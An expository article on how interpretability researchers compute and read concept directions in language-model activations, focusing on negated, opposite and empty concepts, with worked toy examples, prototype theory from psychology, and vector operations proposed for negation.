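# How to read concept directions in language models when the concept is negated, has an opposite or has no instances

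## What is a concept direction, and which concepts make it hard to read?

A concept direction is a standard object in interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. It is a vector that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as "hot" or "French", inside one particular network. To find it, researchers usually run the network on texts that exemplify the concept, average the numbers it computes between input and output, and subtract the same average for another set of texts. They then score a new text for the concept by measuring how far its numbers lie along that vector.

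Low scores are hard to interpret. A text that doesn't say the soup is hot may say that it is cold, deny that it is hot, or be about train timetables, and the recipe does not by itself distinguish these cases. Concepts with no examples are even harder to read, because the recipe depends on averaging over examples.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers, which first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model maps each token to a vector, which its layers then modify in turn. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons, processes each position separately. The vector at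 one layer and one token position is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at a position the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's coordinates as input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing its behaviour. That is one reason to look for meaning in directions rather than in, say, the 1,000th coordinate.

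Attention lets each position use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. In "The soup is not hot", the activation at "hot" can reflect the "not" before it, but the activation at "not" cannot reflect "hot". In "Hot is what the soup is not", the activation at "Hot" is the same whatever follows. An analyst who takes the activation from the wrong position will miss the negation.

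After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the final activation into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that justifies looking for directions is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, put it as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a very simple formal version, in which an activation h is a sum with one vector for each concept that it encodes:

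h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

For "The soup is hot", the sum might include a vector for soup, one for heat and one for the present tense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the important part of the hypothesis is that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. Scalding soup would then have a longer heat component than warm soup. He adds in passing that a constant offset can shift the zero point of all the features, so "no heat" doesn't have to be at the origin of the space.

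The sum has a term for every concept that the activation encodes, but this does not determine how the absence of a concept is represented. The activation for "not hot" might lack the heat vector, contain it reversed, or contain it along with another vector for the negation. Each of these is a sum of vectors, so each is compatible with the hypothesis.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues against it at length. The weak form is hard to refute because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Lee and colleagues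 conclude that a claim is testable only when it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset, and whether the model uses the feature to produce its output or the feature can merely be decoded from the activations. "The hot direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction at one layer of one model, relative to one collection of texts.

### Computing a direction and a score

The most common construction is the difference of means:

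v = mean(concept) − mean(contrast set)

The first term is the average activation over examples of the concept, and the second is the average over the texts that the researcher has chosen for comparison. Both averages come from the same layer, and usually from corresponding positions, such as the last token of each text. The score of a new activation h is its projection on v:

score(h) = h · v

that is, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Some researchers also divide by the length of v, which only changes the scale. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the expectation behind the procedure: the score should rise with the presence of the property in the text.

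The formula guarantees less than that. Because the score is linear, the average score on the concept's examples exceeds the average score on the contrast set by exactly v · v, the squared length of v. Nothing follows about any single text, or about texts that resemble neither set. Moreover, v collects every average difference between the two sets, relevant or not. If the hot sentences are mostly about food and the others are not, v is partly a food direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as contamination by other factors that co-occur in the data. (Whether any average can stand for a concept is an older dispute, from the psychology of categories.)

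Much of what v means therefore depends on the contrast set. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with film reviews. It calls a comparison of "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" bipolar, because it contrasts two opposing evaluations. It calls a comparison of the first sentence with "This film lasts two hours" unipolar, because it contrasts an evaluation with the absence of one. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses a general baseline instead, subtracting the mean activation of 100 baseline words. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses 50 baseline words for concrete nouns such as "Dust" and 20 sentences about a contrasting concept for abstract nouns such as "betrayal". The resulting vectors have much the same name in all these papers, though they represent different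 contrasts.

Some concepts allow only one kind of comparison. Lee and colleagues observe that the Golden Gate Bridge does not fit naturally into a pair of opposing states, as king and queen do. Formal theories therefore treat two-valued concepts and simple categories differently.

### Other ways to read or change an activation

A linear probe is a classifier of the form w · h + b. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to predict a label, such as whether a sentence describes something hot. The vector w plays the same role as v, but it is fitted to predict the labels accurately rather than computed as the difference between two averages. If a probe succeeds, the label can be decoded from that layer, but the model may or may not use that information.

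Steering turns the direction into an intervention. During the model's computation, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + βv

where β sets the strength. The displacement is the same for every input. A positive β should push the output towards the concept. A negative β should push it away, but the sign alone does not settle whether "away from hot" leads to talk of cold or to talk of something other than temperature.

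Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without choosing a concept first. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the standard form, in which an encoder computes a long list of values from the activation, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned vectors weighted by those values, plus a constant. Each entry in the list, together with its vector, is called a latent. After training, researchers name each latent by examining the texts on which its value is largest. The design Peng and colleagues describe sets negative values to zero, so a latent for "hot" can be inactive or active to any degree, but it has no negative values that could represent "cold".

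The logit lens applies a model's unembedding to an activation from a middle layer and lists the output tokens with the highest scores. Researchers also apply it to directions. *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the method, cautions that it captures only some of the information in an activation. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first halfway through the model, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token. Negated concepts may be hard to read with this method because the vocabulary has tokens for "not" and "hot" but ordinarily none for "not hot".

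Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher picks two similar prompts, say "The soup is very hot" and "The soup is not hot", runs the model on the first, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position. If the output moves towards what the first prompt produces, the saved activation was sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference. A separate test, which patches from the prompt without the behaviour into the prompt with it, shows whether the activation was also necessary. The two tests can give different results. Patching does not detect parts of the model that respond to soup, or to temperature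 in general, because they do the same thing in both runs.

### Five cases for one direction

"The soup is hot" asserts the concept "hot", and "The soup is cold" asserts its opposite. Hot and cold are contraries, because soup can't be both but can be neither, as when it is lukewarm. The negation of "hot" is broader than its opposite. It covers everything that isn't hot, including cold soup, lukewarm soup and, taken strictly, numbers, which have no temperature. "The soup is not hot" is a denied mention, meaning a text that names a concept to say that it doesn't apply. Negation and denied mentions need different tests, because negation is a relation between concepts and a denied mention is a piece of text. "The soup is on the table" doesn't mention heat. "The soup is colder than absolute zero" uses an empty concept, one with no instances, because absolute zero is the lowest possible temperature.

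An invented network with only two numbers per activation shows the difficulty. The first number is the soup's warmth in the text (1 for hot, −1 for cold), and the second is 1 if the text is about temperature and 0 if not. Hot sentences are at (1, 1), cold ones at (−1, 1) and unrelated ones at (0, 0). Suppose the denied mention is at (0, 1), because it raises temperature without giving a value, and the impossible soup is at (−1, 1) with the cold soup. The direction for "hot" is (2, 0) if we subtract the cold activations from the hot ones, and (1, 1) if we subtract the unrelated ones.

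| Text | Activation | Score, contrast set "cold" | Score, contrast set unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is hot | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| The soup is cold | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| The soup is not hot | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| The soup is on the table | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The soup is colder than absolute zero | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |

Four of the five texts score below the assertion on both directions, so a low score could come from any of them. The contrast set determines which of the four can be told apart. With cold sentences as the contrast, the denied mention and the text without any mention tie at 0. With unrelated sentences, those two score differently, but cold soup and soup on a table tie. An SAE latent for "hot" could be at its minimum on all four.

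The value 0 has no fixed meaning in a real network either. Adding a constant vector b to every activation would shift every score by b · v but leave v unchanged, because b cancels in the subtraction. The position of the denied mention is also an assumption. A network that ignored "not" would put it at (1, 1), with the full score for "hot", and one that treated "not hot" as "cold" would put it at (−1, 1). Only experiments can determine where a given model puts it.

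The other rows differ in what a text conveys about "hot", but the impossible soup involves a concept, "colder than absolute zero", that itself has no instances. If that concept had its own direction and the direction worked perfectly, every accurate report about soup, stars or freezers would score low on it, so the low score would not distinguish one report from another.

### Three senses of "no instances"

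Calling a concept empty is ambiguous, because the examples in the formula for v are texts. No hot object ever enters the calculation.

Some concepts, such as "colder than absolute zero", have no instances in the world. People still write about them in physics lessons and fiction, so a researcher can average the activations of those sentences as easily as any others. It is less clear what the average represents, since many of the sentences will mention the concept only to deny it.

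A concept can also have instances in the world but none in the training text, the material the model learned from. Suppose a food agency introduces a serving grade called T4, for soup at 70 degrees, after a model's training has ended. Kitchens make T4 soup every day, but nothing in the training text is described as T4. The text may still include many descriptions of soup at 70 degrees, in which case the model lacks the label but perhaps not the concept. A researcher can write new sentences about T4 soup and compute a direction from them, but it is unclear whether that direction is related to the grade or only to soup, numbers and capital letters.

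Instances may also exist but be missing from the examples used to compute the direction. A researcher may want a direction for "scalding" but have only sentences about cold, warm and hot soup. The training text surely describes scalding soup, but the formula still can't produce a direction, because taking the mean of zero examples requires dividing by zero. The researcher has to get a vector some other way, for example by extending the line from warm to hot, which assumes that scalding lies further along that line.

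## Can a learned concept be an average of its instances?

The mean activation on a set of hot sentences is a kind of average instance. In the 1970s psychologists proposed that people's concepts are similar summaries of what their instances are like. Philosophers objected that a concept such as "not a cat" has no such summary. That objection only partly carries over to neural networks, because a concept direction is the difference between two averages. Subtracting the average for cats from the average for non-cats gives a definite rule for "not a cat", even though the average for non-cats gives almost no information by itself.

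### Typical and atypical members

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. Laurence and Margolis (1999) survey the evidence in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*. An older view holds that a concept is a definition, such as "unmarried adult man" for "bachelor". If that were so, everything that meets the definition should be an equally good example. But when the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate fruits from 1 (the best examples) to 7, apples averaged 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. People also confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes about typical members. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the typical members of a category are the ones whose properties many other members share.

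Prototype theory explains these results by replacing the definition with a prototype, a summary of the properties that members tend to have. An item belongs to the category if it is similar enough to the prototype. Laurence and Margolis illustrate this with six properties of birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. On a simple measure of similarity, an item gains a point for each property it has and loses a point for each one it lacks. A robin has all six and scores 6. A chicken only lays eggs, so it scores −4. A small bat that flies and eats insects would score 0, well above the chicken, so the theory needs more properties or unequal weights to classify even birds correctly.

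A prototype need not be an arithmetic average. Some of Rosch's early work implied that it was the best example of the category. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, prefers a more abstract representation of how members resemble one another and differ from non-members. It can record that apples may be red, green, brown or yellow, whereas an average of those colours would be a single colour, possibly one that few apples have. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, count even richer representations as prototypes, including ones with causal relations between features, as long as they show typicality and vagueness and have no clear definition. This broad usage protects the theory from some objections, but it also allows concepts to be prototypes without being averages. Exemplar models, a rival family, store individual instances instead of a summary, compare a new item with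 each of them and average the similarities.

Typicality effects don't establish which of these accounts is right. Rosch herself warned in 1978 that the effects are not a model of mental representation, and she doubted that prototypes were the right model. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman later found that their subjects rated 8 a better even number than 34 and were quicker to recognise it as even, although all the subjects agreed that a number is either even or not. Likewise, an activation score that rises smoothly with typicality does not show that the network represents the concept by a prototype.

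### Prototypes in trained networks

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives both typicality and prototypes from how a very simple network learns. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as that it can fly. It has one layer between input and output and no non-linear steps. This makes it far less powerful than a transformer, but it also means the equations describing its learning can be solved exactly.

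The network learns a series of distinctions, strongest first. In a small world of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Each distinction gives every item i a number tᵢ, and after training the middle layer places the item at a position proportional to tᵢ along an axis. Saxe and colleagues define this number as the item's typicality. On the bird–fish axis, for example, it is positive for birds and negative for fish. The further an item is from zero, the more strongly the network responds to it along that axis, so any measure of performance that improves with the response will favour typical items. The prototype for the distinction is a weighted sum:

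prototype = k × (t₁o₁ + t₂o₂ + … )

Here oᵢ is the list of item i's properties and k is a scaling constant. The sum runs over all the items, with negative weights for those on the other side of the distinction. Suppose the two animals have a typicality of ½ each and the two plants −½ each. The sum is then ½(canary + salmon) − ½(oak + rose), which is the average animal minus the average plant. In this case, what Saxe and colleagues call a category prototype is a difference of means.

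Prototype theory places the best examples of a category near its centre, but on an axis that runs from fish to birds, the most typical fish and birds are at opposite ends. "Not a bird" has no single place on this axis, because it covers both a salmon, which is at the fish end, and a rose, which is near zero.

Saxe and colleagues also give a condition for learning a category at all, in a simplified setting where categories don't overlap. If K items share F features, in a world of N items and M features, the coherence of the category is

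C = S × KF / √(NM)

where S measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. The network does not learn a category whose coherence is 1 or less. With S = 1, 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. "Red and cannot swim" is the researchers' example of a well-defined category that is less coherent than "dog". The formula isn't designed for complements, but it suggests why "not a cat" would be hard to learn as a category of its own. It has a great many items but few features that are common among them and rarer among cats, unless the data list things like the lack of whiskers as features.

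*Bag of Dims*, a study by Nalagatla at Amazon Web Services, provides evidence from large models. He ran each token in a model's vocabulary through the model on its own and kept only the sign of each number in the resulting activation. For each of 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, he chose 50 example tokens as anchors. A category's prototype includes a coordinate if the share of anchors with a plus sign there differs from the share in the rest of the vocabulary by at least 50 percentage points, say 80% against 30%. The prototype records the anchors' usual sign at each of these coordinates. A new token's score is the share of these coordinates where its sign matches the prototype's.

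These scores separate members from non-members very well. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC over the 175 categories was between 0.975 and 0.993 in four language models. A trained linear probe did only slightly better, with 0.9997 against 0.9814. On Gemma 3-4B, the sign patterns also did better than the best single latent of a sparse autoencoder, with 0.952 against 0.824. The sign patterns were less accurate for tokens in running text, where the average AUC was between 0.722 and 0.856 in three models. Nalagatla also reversed the signs of a prototype's coordinates while the models were running. This made the models much less likely to predict the category's tokens next, whereas reversing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect.

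A coordinate counts towards a prototype in this study only if the anchors differ there from the rest of the vocabulary. The prototypes therefore depend partly on this contrast set, and they are not mean activations. The results support the idea that one can detect many concepts by comparing two averages (here, averages of signs), but they are weaker evidence that a model stores an average of a concept's instances, such as an average animal.

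### Concepts without a prototype

Concepts of animals and professions have instances that resemble one another, but many other concepts do not. Laurence and Margolis call this the missing prototypes problem. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that there may be prototypical grandmothers but surely no prototypical properties of "grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists". Some concepts, such as "31st century invention", lack a prototype because people have no view of what the instances are like. Others have instances that are too varied to summarise, such as Laurence and Margolis's examples "frog or lamp", "objects that weigh more than a gram" and "not a wolf". In 1998 Fodor used the name "Uncat Problem" for the lack of prototypes among logically compound concepts.

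Anyone who knows what a cat is can also understand "not a cat", sort things by it and draw conclusions from it. But non-cats include teapots, lawsuits and prime numbers, which have no typical properties in common. A person can therefore have the concept without having a prototype for it, so having a concept can't consist in having a prototype. The same problem arises for concepts without a negation. Laurence and Margolis point out that someone who has never read Don DeLillo can still look for a DeLillo book in a shop and recognise one by the name on the cover, without knowing what his books are typically like.

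Some defenders limit the theory's scope. The psychologist Edward Smith suggested that a class such as objects that weigh forty pounds is arbitrary, and that people may treat a class as a category only if membership supports further inferences. Laurence and Margolis answer that "object that weighs forty pounds" is still a usable concept, and that there are indefinitely many like it, so another theory has to cover them. Other defenders adopt a dual theory, in which a concept has a core, something like a definition, and an optional prototype for quick recognition. "Not a cat" could then have a core built from "not" and "cat" and no prototype. This avoids the objection, but if only the core is essential to a concept, the prototype looks like something people associate with the concept rather than part of it.

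Another possible reply is that non-members also vary in typicality. A fox is closer to being a cat than a teapot is, and on the six bird properties the bat scores 0 while a lorry scores −6. There is some evidence that people find the outer edge of a category as vague as the inner one. Hampton and his student Bayo Aina asked people to sort items into "definitely yes", "possibly" and "definitely no", then to sort them again a week later. The second time, 84% of answers stayed on the same side of the line between "definitely no" and the rest, and the ​figure was the same for the line between "definitely yes" and the rest.

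Grading non-birds this way doesn't produce a prototypical non-bird. The scale measures similarity to birds, so the best non-bird is whatever has least in common with them. Lorries, lawsuits and prime numbers all qualify equally, but they have almost nothing else in common. Even a reliable ranking of non-birds would not imply that there is an average non-bird, because people's ratings reflect more than similarity. Hampton reports Lawrence Barsalou's finding that typicality in ordinary categories also depends on how often people encounter an item and how well it serves some purpose.

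### Combining prototypes with "and" and "not"

Even when concepts have prototypes, they are hard to combine. In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith criticised the standard method of the time, fuzzy set theory, which gives each item a degree of membership between 0 and 1. "Not" subtracts the degree from 1, and "and" takes the lower of two degrees. Laurence and Margolis illustrate the criticism with a striped apple that is an apple to degree 0.3 and striped to degree 0.8. The rule for "and" makes it a striped apple to degree 0.3, although it is an excellent striped apple. It is also "not an apple" to degree 0.7, which makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.3. The right answer is 0, because nothing can be both. Anyone who rescales a concept score to run from 0 to 1 and then applies these rules will get the same contradiction.

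In *The red herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore (1996) argue more generally that concepts can't be prototypes. People can form endlessly many new thoughts, which is possible only if complex concepts get their content from their parts and how those parts fit together. Prototypes don't combine in this way. In the standard example, the typical pet is a cat or a dog and the typical fish is something like a trout, but the typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is a poor example of either. (Laurence and Margolis note that these judgements of typicality are plausible but have not been tested experimentally.) Averages have the same limitation, because the mean activation for pet fish depends on which items are in both sets and can't be calculated from the means for pets and fish alone.

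Edward Smith, Osherson and two colleagues later built a model for simple cases, in which an adjective changes one attribute of the noun's prototype. "Red", for example, moves all the weight on an apple's colour to red. The model's predictions for phrases such as "red vegetable" correlated with people's typicality ratings at 0.70 on average. But the model fails for pet fish and for adjectives that affect several attributes at once. Wooden spoons, for instance, are typically larger than other spoons as well as made of wood.

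Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, defends prototypes by showing that people combine concepts illogically too. In one experiment, 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which of them were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Logically, only activities they had put in both classes should qualify, but they accepted 54% of the sports they had not called games and 25% of the games they had not called sports. They rejected activities they had put in both classes only 11% of the time.

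Hampton's explanation is that people pool the features of the two prototypes. Suppose that "sport" and "game" each have three features and require two of them, and that the combination has all six and requires four. An activity with three features of a sport and one of a game then has too few features to count as a game, but enough to count as a sport which is a game. Pooling is only part of the explanation, because features can also disappear or emerge when concepts are combined. The concept "pets which are birds" loses "cuddly" and "fly south in winter" and gains "lives in cages" and "talks".

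Negated phrases show a similar pattern. In Hampton's studies, people denied that a tent is a dwelling but accepted that it is a dwelling that is not a building. They rarely called a horse a vehicle but often accepted it as a vehicle that is not a machine. These results weaken the objection that prototypes break the rules of logic, since people's judgements break them too. They don't answer the Uncat Problem, because each phrase contains a positive noun that supplies a centre. A "dwelling that is not a building" still has to resemble a dwelling, whereas "not a building" alone has no centre, because it covers things as different as tents, parrots and prime numbers.

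### The average non-cat

Negation differs from "and" in one respect. The average pet fish doesn't follow from the averages for pets and fish, but the average non-cat does follow from the average cat, provided we also know the overall average and how common cats are. Let p be the share of cats among all items. The overall mean is then a weighted average of the two groups:

mean(all) = p × mean(cats) + (1 − p) × mean(non-cats)

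Subtracting mean(all) from each of the three means and rearranging gives

mean(non-cats) − mean(all) = −(p / (1 − p)) × (mean(cats) − mean(all))

The equation holds for whole activations as well as for single numbers. The average non-cat lies on the opposite side of the overall mean from the average cat, and the ratio of its distance from the mean to the average cat's distance depends only on p. In the table, the overall mean is at 0 and the average cat is at 10. The smallest share in the table, 0.0002, is roughly that of 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 248,000.

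| Share of cats | Average non-cat | Average cat minus average non-cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | −0.002 | 10.002 |
| 0.02 | −0.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 20 |

When cats are rare, the average non-cat is nearly the average of everything. The average non-dog and the average non-teapot are close to it too, so none of the three summarizes its own concept well. This is the averaging counterpart of the Uncat Problem.

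One of Nalagatla's controls illustrates this, although he ran it for another purpose. He replaced the 50 anchors with 50 randomly drawn tokens and repeated this 100 times. Nearly all the tokens in such a set are non-animals, so it is a fair sample of "not an animal" (and equally of "not a profession"). When he compared these sets with the rest of the vocabulary, the 99th percentile of their AUCs was between 0.642 and 0.692, depending on the model, which is below the 0.75 a coordinate normally needs to enter a prototype. A random set of non-animals thus has no distinctive pattern when the contrast set is also almost entirely non-animals.

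In the last row of the table, where half the items are cats, the two averages are instead equally far from the overall mean, in opposite directions. A researcher can produce this symmetry without changing the network, by collecting equal numbers of cats and non-cats. Suppose that cats make up 2% of all items, with the average cat at 10 and the average non-cat at −0.2. In a balanced sample the overall mean is 4.9, so relative to that mean the average cat is at 5.1 and the average non-cat at −5.1.

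Swapping the two sets also reverses the direction. The direction for "cat" is mean(cats) − mean(non-cats), and the direction for "not a cat" is mean(non-cats) − mean(cats). This reversal would occur with any two sets, even cats and train timetables, so it is not evidence about how the network handles negation. Similarly, if we exchange the anchors and the rest of the vocabulary in Nalagatla's sign patterns, the same coordinates qualify and every sign flips. A reversal is informative only when the data allow another result, for example when one direction compares hot sentences with neutral ones and the other compares cold sentences with neutral ones.

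### A region around a prototype, or one side of a boundary

An average alone does not determine what counts as a cat. We could count everything within a certain distance of the average cat, which gives a ball-shaped region. Non-cats are then everything outside the ball, a region with no centre of the same kind. A second ball around the average non-cat would not separate non-cats from cats. Suppose cats lie between 9 and 11 on the scale above, and non-cats are spread from −60 to 60 with an average of −0.2. A ball around −0.2 that is large enough to include a non-cat at 40 also includes every cat.

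Alternatively, we could accept whatever is closer to the average cat than to the average of a contrast set. Hampton describes everyday categories in similar terms. Chairs, stools, benches and sofas each have a prototype, and people classify an object by the prototype it most resembles. Let a be the average cat and b the average of the contrast set. An activation h is closer to a when

(h − a) · (h − a) < (h − b) · (h − b)

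Multiplying out puts h · h on both sides, where it cancels. What remains is

h · (a − b) > (a · a − b · b) / 2

The left side is the score of h on the difference of means, and the right side is a constant. The boundary is therefore flat, halfway between the two averages and at right angles to the line that joins them. The regions on either side of a flat boundary have the same form, so the rule for "not a cat" is the rule for "cat" with the direction reversed and the sign of the constant changed. A linear probe also has a flat boundary.

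The symmetry depends on having only two averages. With separate prototypes for chairs, stools, benches and sofas, an object counts as a chair only if it is on the chair side of three flat boundaries. "Not a chair" then covers the stools, benches and sofas together, and no single direction need separate them from the chairs. (Whether some other vector operation could stand for "not" is a separate question.)

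The ball and the flat boundary also give different results for extreme cases. If the average cat is at 10 and the average non-cat is at −0.2, the flat boundary is at 4.9. An item at 40 is on the cat side and scores four times as high as the average cat, but a ball around the cats would exclude it. The usual picture of a prototype as the centre of a cluster fits the ball, while Saxe and colleagues' axes, which have the most typical items at the ends, fit the flat boundary better.

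The flat boundary also depends on the contrast set, not only on the average cat. Prototypes in psychology depend on comparison too, since Hampton's version includes how members differ from non-members. But the average of all non-cats can serve as a reference point without being a prototype of anything, even if no non-cat resembles it. So a difference of means that sorts cats from non-cats perfectly is not evidence that the network represents an average non-cat, or represents non-cats separately at all.

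The direction isn't evidence of a stored average cat either, because infinitely many pairs of averages have the same difference. Only the constant in the inequality specifies where the boundary lies along the direction. Steering doesn't use that constant, so adding the difference between two averages to an activation may not bring it near either average.

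## What vector could stand for "not X"?

If the direction for "cat" is computed from only two averages, reversing it gives a rule for "not a cat". But the vector a network computes for the phrase "not a cat" need not be the reverse of its vector for "cat". Researchers have proposed several other operations for negation, mostly for older models that give each word a single fixed vector, but none passes every reasonable test. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the vectors for negated phrases carry a signal for "not", but a search for "no cat" still tends to rank pictures of cats above pictures without them.

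### Five operations on one vector

A made-up network, for example, might represent a colour with four numbers. The first is 1 for every colour, the second and third give the hue, and the fourth is 0 unless the text contains a negation. Red is (1, 1, 0, 0) and green, its opposite in hue, is (1, −1, 0, 0). Yellow is (1, 0, 1, 0) and blue is (1, 0, −1, 0). An unrelated word such as "loud" is (0, 0, 0, 0).

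The simplest candidate is reversal:

not x = −x

This turns red into (−1, −1, 0, 0). The minus sign also applies to the first number, which marks red as a colour.

Dominic Widdows and Stanley Peters (2003) proposed removing a component instead. Their operation represents "a not b" rather than "not b" alone, so it needs a starting vector a:

a not b = a − (a · b / b · b) b

If a is the general word "colour", at (1, 0, 0, 0), then "colour not red" is (½, −½, 0, 0), which is at right angles to red.

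According to Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, the vector for "not red" should stay close to other colours, because something that isn't red normally still has a colour. They split a word's vector into a domain d (here, being a colour) and a value v (the hue), and invert only the value:

not (d, v) = (d, −μv), with μ between 0 and 1

With μ = ½, "not red" is (1, −½, 0, 0).

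A fourth idea comes from how people use negation in conversation. Someone who says that a car isn't red usually suggests that it is some other likely colour. Kruszewski, Paperno, Bernardi and Baroni (2016) put this in the title of their article, *There is no logical negation here, but there are alternatives*. A simple formula for the idea, though not one taken from their article, is a weighted average of the alternatives:

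not x = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … , where the weights add up to 1

If yellow, green and blue have equal weights, "not red" is (1, −⅓, 0, 0). This is the average non-red colour, calculated the same way as the average non-cat, but only over colours. At a traffic light, "not red" would be half yellow and half green, which gives (1, −½, ½, 0).

Finally, a network could add the same vector n to every negated concept:

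not x = x + n

With n = (0, 0, 0, 1), "not red" is (1, 1, 0, 1). The table gives each result and its dot products with the vectors for four ordinary words.

| Operation | "Not red" | Red | Blue | Green | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal from "colour" | (½, −½, 0, 0) | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Value inversion, μ = ½ | (1, −½, 0, 0) | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 0 |
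| Average alternative | (1, −⅓, 0, 0) | ⅔ | 1 | 1⅓ | 0 |
| Shared "not" vector | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After reversal, "loud" matches "not red" better than "blue" does. The shared vector has the opposite problem, because it gives "not red" exactly the same scores as "red". The three operations in between rank the words sensibly, except that they all score "green" above "blue", although neither is red. Value inversion and the average alternative point the same way within the hue because the four hues are evenly spaced.

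### Four tests of negation

In logic, "not not X" is X. Negation also reverses entailment. Everything scarlet is red, so everything that isn't red isn't scarlet. In conversation, "not X" is usually still about the same subject as X. "Not X" and "not Y" should also remain distinct.

| Operation | Double negation | Entailment | X's subject | "Not X" differs from "not Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Restores X | Reverses | Lost | Yes |
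| Removal | Same as one negation | No guarantee | Depends on a | Only if a overlaps with X or Y |
| Value inversion | Partly restores X | Reverses within a domain | Kept | Yes |
| Average alternative | Depends on the weights | No guarantee | Kept | Less with more alternatives |
| Shared "not" vector | Gives x + 2n | Does not reverse | Kept | Yes |

For the entailment column, suppose A entails B when B − A belongs to some fixed set of allowed differences. Reversal passes because (−A) − (−B) is again B − A. The shared vector fails because n cancels, leaving A − B, which has the wrong sign.

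Hermann and colleagues reject the double-negation test for ordinary language. They argue that "good" is more positive than "not bad", and that "not not good" and "not not bad" both end up near the middle. Their formula reproduces this because two negations multiply the value by μ². With μ = ½, red's hue goes from 1 to −½ after one negation and to ¼ after two.

Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, aims for logical negation instead. She objects that removal makes a word and its negation two different kinds of object, since "dog" is one vector but "not dog" is the whole space at right angles to it. Her solution is to represent both by matrices. The matrix P for "dog" keeps only an activation's component along the dog vector, and

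not P = I − P

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Negating twice gives I − (I − P) = P.

Negation also reverses entailment. Suppose the vectors for dogs, cats and teapots are at right angles to one another, and write only the diagonal of each matrix. A entails B if B − A has no negative entries. "Dog" is (1, 0, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1, 0), so "dog" entails "mammal". "Not a dog" is (0, 1, 1) and "not a mammal" is (0, 0, 1). Since (0, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0), "not a mammal" entails "not a dog", as it should.

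This representation loses the subject, because "not a dog" now covers teapots as fully as cats. In a large space, "not a dog" and "not a teapot" also become nearly identical. With 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between their matrices (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) is 998/999. This similarity is logically defensible, since almost everything is neither a dog nor a teapot.

Lewis tested the operation on pairs of short sentences such as "dogs run" and "mammals move". A baseline that compared only the nouns identified the direction of entailment with an AUC of 0.926 on plain sentences and 0.921 when she negated the nouns. These scores are close, as expected, because her measure of entailment gives "not B entails not A" exactly the same value as "A entails B". Of the methods that combined noun and verb, the one that scored best on plain sentences fell from 0.960 to 0.874 when she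 negated the nouns.

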